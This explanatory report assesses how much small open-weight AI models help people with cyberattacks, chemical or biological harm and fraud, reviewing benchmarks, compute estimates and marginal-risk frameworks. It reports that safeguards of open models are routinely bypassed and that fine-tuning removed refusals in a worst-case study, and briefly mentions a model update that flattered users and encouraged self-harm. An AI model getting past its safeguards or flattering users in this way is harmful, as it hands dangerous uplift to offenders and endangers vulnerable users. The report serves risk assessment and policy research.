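# How Large Must an Open AI Model Be to Help People Do Harm? The Evidence on Models Under 10 Billion Parameters

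## Small open models and the meaning of uplift

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes each token through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the adjustable numbers in that series are the model's parameters. Developers set these by training, in which the program predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of existing text and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. The best-known commercial models run in data centres, but others are small enough to run on a laptop, and anyone can get a copy of them.

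In this report, a small model has fewer than 10 billion parameters in total. It is unclear whether such models help people with cyberattacks, chemical harm, harassment or fraud any more than a search engine does, and how large a model must be before it does.

Most small models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and modify their parameters, or weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these models from fully open-source ones, because developers who publish the weights usually keep the training data and training code private. A user needs only the weights to run or modify a model.

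Publishing an open model is also irreversible. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers. After outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the old one. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, because the copies are on machines it does not control. It also cannot see what people do with them. Refusals don't offer much protection either. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that its researchers and the non-profit FAR.AI found that users could get past the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models tested, so a model's ability, rather than its refusals,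 limits the help it can give.

An open model's size affects how much control over its use is lost. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, noted that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent takedown requests. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since few others can afford to run and adapt them. Neither constraint applies to a model that runs on a laptop. Small models are the easiest to use undetected, but other things being equal, they are also the least capable.

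### What a small model needs to run

A computer has to hold a model's parameters in memory while the model runs. Developers commonly publish them at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, so 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB. Quantization reduces this by storing each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, the same parameters take up 4 GB. Google lists 17.9 GB at 16 bits and 4.5 GB at 4 bits for its 8-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, including some overhead.

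A model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text. *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements*, from the University of Virginia's Research Computing service, gives figures for two models of the previous Gemma family. At 4 bits and with about 4,000 tokens of text, which is a few pages, the 4-billion-parameter model needs an extra 0.4 GB and the 12-billion-parameter model an extra 0.8 GB. With 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the extra memory rises to 11.6 GB and 25.6 GB. A model of 8 billion parameters working on a few pages should therefore fit in 5 or 6 GB, which many ordinary laptops have to spare, but the same laptops may well run out of memory on a whole book.

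Quantizing a finished model, which means rounding its parameters, often makes it worse. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes simulating the rounding during training so that the model learns to compensate. Google used this method, with a special format for phones, to fit its smallest Gemma 4 model into about 1 GB. Most published test scores come from less compressed copies, so they may overstate what a person gets from the version on a phone.

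Two other techniques, distillation and fine-tuning, change what the parameters hold. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model learns to imitate the larger one's answers, and often the worked reasoning behind them, which it might never have learned from raw text. This is one reason smaller models keep gaining abilities that once required larger ones. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower set of examples to adapt it to some purpose. Google warns that this takes far more memory than running the model. A laptop that runs a model easily may therefore be unable to fine-tune it. This limits misuse less than it might seem to, because one person with better equipment can make a harmful version and share it with everyone else, as Tse and colleagues point out about open models in general.

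### Total and active parameters

Parameter counts in model names can mislead, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one such design, known as a mixture of experts. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 blocks of parameters, the "experts", and a small routing component picks four of them for every token. The model stores 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion per token. The number in use, called the active parameters, largely determines how fast the model runs. The computer still has to keep all 20.9 billion in memory, because the next token may call for different experts. Most of the parameters take up only 4.25 bits each, so the model runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. It can therefore run on a laptop even though its total parameter count is above the 10-billion threshold.

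Gemma 4 E4B is a small model, with fewer than 10 billion parameters on either of two counts. Google DeepMind, which built it, counts 4.5 billion "effective" parameters (the "E" in the name) and 8 billion with embeddings, which are large tables that hold a set of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The company leaves embeddings out of the lower figure because the model looks entries up in them and does little arithmetic with them, but they still take up memory.

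| Model | Parameters stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) | Memory to load at about 4 bits | Under 10 billion in total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 | 2.3 (effective) | 2.9 GB | Yes |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 | 4.5 (effective) | 4.5 GB | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 | 3.6 | about 14 GB | No |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25.2 | 3.8 | 14.4 GB | No |

The total number of parameters a model stores appears to affect its ability as well as the memory it needs. Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture of experts, uses slightly fewer parameters per token than E4B but stores three times as many. Google DeepMind reports that the 26B model scores 82.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while E4B scores 58.6%. Their ratings on competitive programming problems are 1718 and 940. The two models may also have been trained differently, so the difference in stored parameters may not explain the whole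 gap. Still, a result for a model with 4 billion active parameters is poor evidence of what a model with 4 billion parameters in total can do.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer spends on training a model. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six operations per parameter come from two steps. Passing one token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

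Llama 3 8B, for example, is an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the Llama 3 family was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. The estimated training compute for the 8B model is therefore 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest model in the family, with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly fifty times as much.

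A small model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it is trained on much more text. In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission calculates 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. The second model is less than a sixth of the size of the first but took nearly twice the compute. Training compute also varies between models of the same size. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, puts the Chinese model Qwen3-8B at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than double the figure for Llama 3 8B.

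For a mixture of experts, *ÜberWeb* uses only the active parameters in the formula, because only those do arithmetic on a given token. Such a model can store a great deal with modest compute. Distillation further weakens the link between compute and ability. The European Commission does not require a developer to count the compute used to train the larger "parent" model, so the official figure for a distilled model can leave out much of the compute behind its abilities. Both effects matter for laws that use a compute threshold to decide which developers have duties.

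### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success, or in the scale of what they can do, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. The most important comparison here is with the search baseline, which is what the same person achieves with a search engine and other ordinary resources but no AI model. Measuring uplift requires measuring how people perform both with the model and without it. A test of whether a model answers dangerous questions correctly measures neither. It can show that the model could be useful to someone, but that person might find the same answers quickly with a search engine.

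Early research on open models often skipped the comparison. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, called one study from MIT a "cautionary tale" for leaving out both closed models and web search. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a remedy that they borrowed from computer security. They ask about marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond what closed models or older technology already make possible, and they divide the analysis into six steps:

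1. Name the threat: who would do what, by what means and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, against this list and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said that those six studies, taken alone, did not show that open models had made society less safe, but they did not call the studies wrong.

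They then worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open one. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of people who had not consented. People had already used open models to make such images in large numbers, the models ran on a phone or laptop, and plausible defences looked weak. The verdict on software flaws concerns the models of early 2024 and is weak evidence about today's. But the two cases still show that the same kind of technology, equally free to download, can add a lot of risk in one use and little in another.

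A few months later, NTIA adopted a stricter version of the approach in a report required by an executive order from President Biden. To count as marginal, a risk must meet three conditions. It must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to fall under the order. And it must come from future releases, beyond the risk from open models already in circulation. The agency concluded that the evidence was insufficient to decide whether restrictions were warranted, and recommended monitoring instead.

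The second comparison made small models part of the background against which NTIA measured other risks, so any help they gave offenders counted as normal. The order defined the models of concern as having at least "tens of billions of parameters", and NTIA took this to exclude anything under 10 billion. The agency listed the exclusion among its limitations and noted that better designs and training could make a model below this threshold as capable as older models above it. Newer work has not filled the gap. The framework by Tse and colleagues covers only open models near the frontier of ability.

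Critics of marginal risk object that its baseline moves. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than those already available, the total danger can rise a lot without any single release looking serious. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and adds that AI developers choose different baselines, which makes their assessments hard to compare. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers it useful to compare a model with internet search, but a slippery slope to compare it with every other available model, because models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread. NTIA itself had cautioned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

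The search baseline avoids most of this drift because it leaves out AI models. But it counts help as uplift even when an offender could get the same help from dozens of other free models, in which case holding back one of them would change very little. Uplift over search shows whether small models as a class help people do harm, while marginal risk over existing models shows whether one more release would make things worse. A small model can therefore provide large uplift over search while adding almost no marginal risk.

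### Knowledge, labour and volume

A model can raise a person's chances of doing harm in several ways, and its size matters more for some than for others. It can supply knowledge the person lacks. It can do skilled work for them, such as writing a program they could not write themselves. It can also do easy work in large volume, such as writing ten thousand different messages.

Web search is a strong alternative to a model only when a person needs knowledge. A search engine finds facts, often with a source that the reader can check, but it does not write custom programs or hold a conversation with a stranger. For skilled work, the realistic alternatives are learning the skill or hiring someone. A person who needs volume can recruit more people or use ordinary software that sends everyone the same text.

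Small models are also at a disadvantage in knowledge, because they have fewer parameters in which to store facts. When OpenAI tested its two open models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-20b scored 71.5% and the much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1%, a gap the company attributes to size. On a mathematics competition, where long reasoning matters more than stored facts, they scored 91.7% and 92.5%. Below 10 billion parameters, however, reasoning can weaken along with knowledge. Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 E4B scored 42.5% on a similar competition and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model scored 89.2%, a wider gap than on the science questions.

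*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of how such help turns into damage, but only for cyberattacks. It estimates the yearly harm from a type of attack using four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. It breaks each attempt into steps, each with its own probability. The companion methods paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), starts from the risk without language models, drawn from historical rates and case studies, and treats whatever AI adds as marginal risk.

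This structure lets Murray and colleagues separate "efficacy uplift", a better chance that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", more attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack richer or better-defended victims. In seven of the nine scenarios they modelled, the best AI systems of the time raised the expected harm, though no single quantity explained the increase in all seven. The numbers rest on expert judgement and on estimates by language models that stood in for experts, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on them. They also concern leading models, not small ones. In the scenario that human experts assessed, their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attempts, than for probabilities of success, so volume uplift may be harder to forecast than efficacy uplift.

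### Two invented examples

The calculation for a difficult task is very different from the one for a mass mailing. The numbers in both examples below are made up.

If a task has five stages that must all succeed, and a beginner with a search engine has a 50% chance at each, the chance of finishing is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If a model's slightly better guidance raises the chance at each stage to 60%, the chance of finishing rises to 0.6^5, or about 8%. The beginner is then about two and a half times as likely to succeed, because the small gains compound across the stages.

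Errors compound too. If one piece of bad advice from the model cuts the chance of success at a single stage to 0.3 while the other four stay at 0.6, the overall chance is 0.6^4 × 0.3, or about 4%, and nearly all of the gain is lost. If the bad advice pushed that stage below about 0.24, the beginner would do worse than with the search engine alone.

This assumes that the person gets one attempt at each stage. Someone who notices a failure and can try again is more likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, two independent attempts will produce at least one success 51% of the time. Bad advice therefore does the most to prevent success where a mistake stays hidden until the end or where materials are hard to replace. When computer code fails to run, by contrast, the failure is obvious at once. Beginners have the most to gain from a model, but they are also the least able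 to recognise its errors.

In the second example, a fraudster writes 1,000 messages by hand and gets 10 replies, a rate of 1%. A small model writes slightly worse messages, and the reply rate drops to 0.8%, but the fraudster can now send 100,000 of them and get 800 replies. A bad message costs the sender almost nothing and does not make the next one less likely to get a reply. The reply rate would have to fall to a hundredth of its original level before the fraudster got no more replies than by writing by hand.

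Defences can change this result more than the quality of the text does. If a mail filter stops 99% of the bulk messages and lets the handwritten ones through, 8 replies remain, fewer than the fraudster had to begin with. Software for sending one text to many people is decades old, so the model's uplift is only the extra replies that varied or personal wording brings, plus any help in answering replies.

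The size threshold may therefore differ between tasks. To finish a five-stage task half the time, a person needs a success rate of about 87% at every stage, so a model that brings a beginner to that level has to be reliable across the whole task. A far smaller model may be enough for the mass mailing, which only needs passable text. Even for a single task, the threshold depends on the user. An expert who already succeeds 90% of the time at each stage finishes the task 59% of the time, and has no use for advice that raises a beginner's success rate to 60% at each stage.

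## Chemistry and biology tests of small models

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to try to make a chemical or biological weapon with and without a model, so most of the published evidence comes from proxy tests. These measure knowledge or skills that researchers think are linked to the ability to make such weapons. Small models do very well on the best-known proxy test and much worse on some others.

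### The WMDP test

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice exam that a group of academics and technical consultants published in 2024. According to Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The biology questions cover subjects such as virology, genetic methods and past weapons programmes, and the chemistry questions cover how someone might obtain and use chemical weapons or explosives. The group removed the most sensitive material before publication. The remaining questions test closely related knowledge, on the assumption that a model that has it probably has the most dangerous knowledge too.

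A correct answer on WMDP shows that a model can pick out a fact from four options. Someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon has to know what to ask without a list of answers, obtain materials that suppliers and governments may control, find suitable equipment and carry out the steps in the right order. They also need tacit skill, which people learn by doing laboratory work and rarely write down. Some WMDP questions touch on practical know-how, but answering them in writing takes no practical skill. Shanghai AI Lab divides the route to a biological attack into six stages and places the kind of knowledge these questions test mainly in the first two, ideation and design. It thinks the main barrier is often the practical work of the building stage.

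The format also lets models score points without knowing the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They made a stricter version by removing every question that three other models could guess from the answers alone, which left 868 of the 1,273 questions. If the chemistry part has the same weakness, part of any model's chemistry score comes from good guessing.

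### Scores by model size

Shanghai AI Lab ran WMDP on 18 models that were available by July 2025. Three of them are small: Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, and Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The lab also tested whether the models could find mistakes in ordinary biology procedures, using ProtocolQA, which is multiple-choice, and BioLP-Bench, which is not. In BioLP-Bench, the model has to identify the error that would make a procedure fail and ignore changes that do not matter.

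| Model | Parameters (billions) | WMDP chemistry | WMDP biology | ProtocolQA | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 53.7% | 73.5% | 19.4% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 53.2% | 71.6% | 46.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 8 | 61.8% | 78.6% | 52.8% | 12.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 | 65.0% | 79.4% | 47.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 32 | 67.2% | 83.4% | 63.0% | 18.9% |
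| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 65.7% | 83.2% | 40.7% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 69.4% | 85.1% | 45.4% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 685 | 78.9% | 86.3% | 76.9% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI o4-mini (reasoning) | not published | 71.8% | 87.7% | 64.8% | 45.1% |
| Human experts | – | 43.3% | 60.5% | 79.0% | 38.4% |

Every model scored higher than the experts on WMDP. The lowest chemistry score, from Llama 3.1 8B, was ten points above the experts' score. Larger models did better, but the gains were modest for the difference in size. Llama 3.1 405B has fifty times as many parameters as the 8B model and scored 16 points higher in chemistry and about 14 points higher in biology.

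The small models were much worse at finding mistakes in procedures. On BioLP-Bench, none of the three answered more than an eighth of the questions correctly, and Qwen2.5 7B scored about the same as chance on ProtocolQA. A few closed models, including o4-mini, beat the experts on BioLP-Bench.

Reasoning made more difference here than size. On ProtocolQA, Qwen3 8B scored 29.6% when it answered at once and 52.8% when it first worked through the problem in writing. Qwen3 32B, four times as large, scored 46.3% when it answered at once. Among the Llama models, which had no reasoning mode, the 8B version did as well as the 405B one. A size threshold based on 2024 models may therefore be too high to cover small models that reason.

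### When every model beats the experts

If a model with 7 billion parameters and every larger model pass the expert baseline, the baseline cannot show at what size dangerous ability begins. The baseline is also weak, because each WMDP figure comes from just two specialists, who answered without outside resources. The questions also cover many fields, which favors a model that has read about all of them over a person who knows one or two well. The lab reports no search baseline, so its results do not measure uplift.

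A model can also beat the experts on WMDP without mastering the subject. On a separate set of 675 questions about chemical toxicity and safety, no model of any size reached 50%. The best model scored 47.7%, and Qwen3 8B scored 38.7%, slightly more than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

A low WMDP score would be more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot recognise the facts is unlikely to explain them well. Shanghai AI Lab concludes from the high scores that hazardous chemical knowledge could be "readily accessible" in current models, which would lower barriers to misuse. But it also notes that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, answered 60% to 75% of WMDP correctly, and that earlier studies of a range of models found no significant uplift over internet access alone. All three small models now score above 70% in biology, but a model can evidently score that high without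 measurably helping a person, at least in studies of the kind done so far.

The lab's warning threshold for chemistry has a different problem: it counts refusals, which users of open models can get past. The lab averages five figures for each model, three error rates on tests of chemical knowledge and two refusal rates on sets of harmful requests. It recommends extra precautions for models that score below 51.3%. Llama 3.1 8B scores about 68% and Qwen2.5 7B about 41%, so only Qwen falls below the threshold. But their WMDP chemistry scores are within a point of each other, and Llama did slightly better on the three knowledge tests together. The difference comes entirely from refusals, with Llama refusing 93% of the requests in one set and Qwen refusing 4%. The two models are therefore probably much closer in risk than their overall scores suggest.

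### School chemistry and calculation

*ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) tests school chemistry with 4,100 questions at four levels: elementary quizzes, Indian textbooks for grades 9 and 10, textbooks for grades 11 and 12, and the national entrance exam JEE Main. Baranwal and Vyas ran the test on 40 open models, chosen from the top of a public ranking in five size classes, and on several of OpenAI's closed models.

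The best 7-billion-parameter model scored 92% on the elementary multiple-choice questions and 58% on the entrance exam questions. A 9-billion-parameter model based on Google's Gemma 2 scored 93% and 60%. Scores dropped less for larger models, from 97% to 71% for the best in the 70-billion class and from 97% to 76% for OpenAI's o1. But one 14-billion-parameter model scored 74% on the exam questions, higher than any larger open model. The top 100 students typically score 97% to 100% in chemistry on the real exams, although they did not answer this exact selection of questions.

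The two hardest levels follow the same syllabus, but scores dropped by an average of 13 points between them. Baranwal and Vyas attribute the drop to the longer chains of steps in the exam questions, which often combine several concepts and require unit conversions. This is consistent with how small errors compound in tasks with many steps. Chemistry software did not help GPT-4o, which scored 71% on the exam questions by itself and 68% when it could use such software through a system called ChemCrow.

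Questions with a numerical answer are harder still, because there are no options to choose between. ChemDFM, a chemistry model with 8 billion parameters, got 46% of the elementary calculations right and 15% of those from the exam. Qwen3 8B scored 45% and 11%, but its figures look unreliable. In the same runs it scored 14% on the multiple-choice exam questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in how the test collected or scored its answers. The same fault may have lowered ChemDFM's results. The main group's multiple-choice scores are firmer evidence, and they suggest that a model of this size can outscore weapons specialists on WMDP and still get about four in ten questions wrong on an exam for school-leavers.

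### Remembering facts and looking them up

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, studied how much a small model's hazardous knowledge depends on its training text. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch, one on the full collection of text and the others on versions without the documents that filters had linked to biological threats. The stricter filter removed between 8% and 9% of all documents, including a good deal of harmless biology. The researchers made up the difference so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per model, roughly a thirtieth of the estimate for Llama 3 8B.

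The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the public WMDP biology test. They then used a harder version, in which a model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on other subjects did not suffer. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of related text.

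Two models of the same size, trained with the same compute, can therefore contain very different amounts of knowledge about a dangerous subject. Parameter count alone doesn't determine how much hazardous knowledge a model has, because much depends on what the developer leaves in the training text. However, these models were weak for their size. The three small models that Shanghai AI Lab tested scored 72% to 79% on the same biology questions. It is also uncertain how well filtering would work on a model trained for much longer.

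Filtering had much less effect when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and tested the models with and without the summary in the prompt. With the summary, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well, because they could read the facts instead of having to remember them.

A search engine might therefore partly make up for a small model's limited memory for facts, but the experiment did not test whether the model could find the right passage, judge whether to trust it or combine it with others. The researchers chose the right passage for the model each time, and they designed the questions so that a person with no expertise could easily answer them from the summary.

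O'Brien and colleagues also raise a more basic objection in a footnote. If a model can find the information with a search tool, a person can use the same tool directly, so the model is likely to add little. Search may bring a small model closer to a large one without making a person with the small model much more capable than a person with only the search engine. The model would then help by reading faster than a person can, explaining technical language or combining several sources. A multiple-choice test does not measure the value of that help.

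### OpenAI's worst-case study

Most of these scores come from models as their developers released them, and a determined user might be able to make the models more capable. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find the upper limit of gpt-oss-120b's abilities before their employer, OpenAI, released it. They trained the model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

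In biology, the researchers compared the specially trained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. It did better than human experts on long written answers but worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it for that task. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. Much of the improvement came from web browsing and from the model no longer refusing to answer. This supports the idea that search can make up for missing knowledge, but the model tested has more than ten times as many parameters as a small one.

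OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology text in the training data for gpt-oss, which seems to have had little effect, whereas O'Brien and colleagues got a large effect by removing nearly all such text. In the study, gpt-oss scored about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, and the two also scored about equally well on general tests.

In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved very little. The tests used hacking puzzles and simulated computer networks, and gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test where either model had any success. Without hints, no model could complete an attack on any of the simulated networks. Web access helped with only 4% of the puzzles. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with knowledge of hacking. It would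 need an estimated 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

The argument for releasing gpt-oss had two parts. First, the specially trained version was mostly weaker than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of biological ability. A model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could otherwise do. Second, the release would add little to the risk already posed by existing open models. OpenAI reported in its model card that, on most of the biology tests, at least one of those models came close to the specially trained gpt-oss without any special training of its own. In the version of their paper presented at the ICLR machine-learning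 conference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) say they believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

The second part is stronger because the researchers did not give the other open models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated those models' abilities and overestimated what gpt-oss added. The first part depends on OpenAI's own judgement of o3, and the margin was narrow, since the company had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology a few weeks earlier. No one measured whether novices did better with gpt-oss than without it, although the definition of High depends on that. Wallace and colleagues accept that their training data was limited and that better tools might have drawn out more ability. They also raise the "boiling frog" objection to marginal risk against their own argument.

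Wallace and colleagues studied only the larger of the two gpt-oss models because it was more capable. The same limit presumably holds for gpt-oss-20b and for the small models of mid-2025, which were weaker still. It may not hold for later small models, since Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

### What developers publish

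Few developers of open models have tested them this way. Wallace and colleagues say that developers of recent releases relied on how often a model refuses unsafe requests, citing, for example, the reports on Google's first Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3. Such rates are little help in judging what a model can do once someone has removed the refusals.

Independent testing has not kept up either. The second edition of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers five kinds of risk, but not chemistry or biology. General science scores give a rough idea of how newer small models compare. In the 2025 edition, Qwen3 8B scored 57.6% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Google DeepMind reports for Gemma 4 E4B, a model of the same size. If the two tests are comparable, Gemma 4 E4B may answer questions about hazardous chemistry about as well as Qwen3 8B, unless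 Google removed more of that material from the training text than Qwen's developers did.

O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their training text. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much of it there was or how they tested the result. Without those details, outsiders have no good way to tell whether a small model scores low because of its size or because of its training text, which a developer can change without making the model larger.

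## Cybersecurity tests of small models

Researchers can test hacking more directly than chemistry or biology. They can set up a computer with known weaknesses, cut it off from the internet, let a model attack it and check whether it got in. Even so, most published tests cover only part of what an attacker does. The work falls roughly into five stages:

1. Search a large codebase, which may have tens of thousands of files, for code worth examining.
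2. Spot what is wrong in a given piece of code.
3. Tell real flaws from false alarms.
4. Build a working attack on a real flaw.
5. Operate inside a computer or network after getting in.

The first four stages come from *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026) by Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security company AISLE. Fort argues that a model can be good at one stage and poor at the next. Attackers don't always need every stage. For example, someone who exploits a published flaw that a company hasn't patched can skip the first three.

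### AISLE's tests of the Mythos flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model could find and exploit software flaws, Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, so that they could secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available. Within two days, Fort published a test of whether cheaper models could find two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

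Fort gave each model a single function, a named block of code that does one job, and some explanation of the program around it, so the models did not have to search through the program. Each model had one attempt and no tools. The first flaw had been in FreeBSD, a free operating system, for 17 years, and let an attacker take complete control of some machines over a network. All eight models found it, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

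The second flaw, in the related system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and much harder to spot, because seeing it takes several steps of arithmetic. The larger gpt-oss-120b recovered the whole chain of reasoning and proposed a fix close to the real one. gpt-oss-20b missed all of it, and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the first flaw, answered that the code was secure. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings with Public Models*, two large closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both found the FreeBSD flaw, but only Claude found the OpenBSD one.

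None of the open models that Fort tested has fewer than 10 billion parameters in total, so the result is only indirect evidence about models below that size. Fort describes gpt-oss-20b by its active parameters, which are far fewer than its total. Press coverage obscured this difference. In the headline of *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, The Decoder credited "small open models" with finding the same bugs.

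The main reply came from another security company, Semgrep. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five large models, two of them from open-model developers, the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. In 40 runs per flaw, no model gave a complete and correct account. The models reported the right function as their main finding in one run for OpenBSD and two for FreeBSD. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, four of the five models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in at least seven of eight runs, but most answers on the OpenBSD flaw were still incomplete.

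Much of the models' success evidently came from having the code isolated for them. Fort's prompts also contained hints, including one that pointed to the kind of arithmetic error behind the OpenBSD flaw. Fort accepts that the scores are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, but argues that well-designed software can isolate the code for them.

### False alarms

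After Fort published the results, a reader gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six of the models three times each on both versions. All six found the flaw in the original code in every run. On the repaired code, they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs, including all three by gpt-oss-20b. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. For most of the others, a perfect score on the original code is weak evidence that they can detect the flaw, since they would have reported one whether or not it was there.

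This matters because most code is harmless. Suppose a model flags all of a thousand functions, and only one is flawed. It has found the flaw, but only 0.1% of its reports are correct. At ten minutes per report, one person would need about four working weeks to check them all.

A more selective model that catches the flaw but wrongly flags 15% of the 999 harmless functions still produces about 150 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its reports are correct. For half to be correct, it could wrongly flag only one of the 999. A 15% false-alarm rate is realistic for large models. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports rates of 15% to 46% for leading general-purpose models, and 9.7% for the specialised security model that it favours.

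False alarms matter less to an attacker who can check reports quickly, because one real flaw may be enough. A beginner who cannot tell real flaws from invented ones gains little from a list of reports that are almost all wrong.

Small models have done poorly in tests of whether they can recognise flawed code. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, tested a model with about 4 billion parameters that outputs a score instead of text. Given a flawed function and a harmless one, each picked at random, the model scored the flawed one higher about 73% of the time. When the flawed function was paired with its own repaired version, that fell to 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

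*Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that most models, including some with about 7 billion parameters, spotted flawed code with around 50% accuracy, which rose to about 60% after special training.

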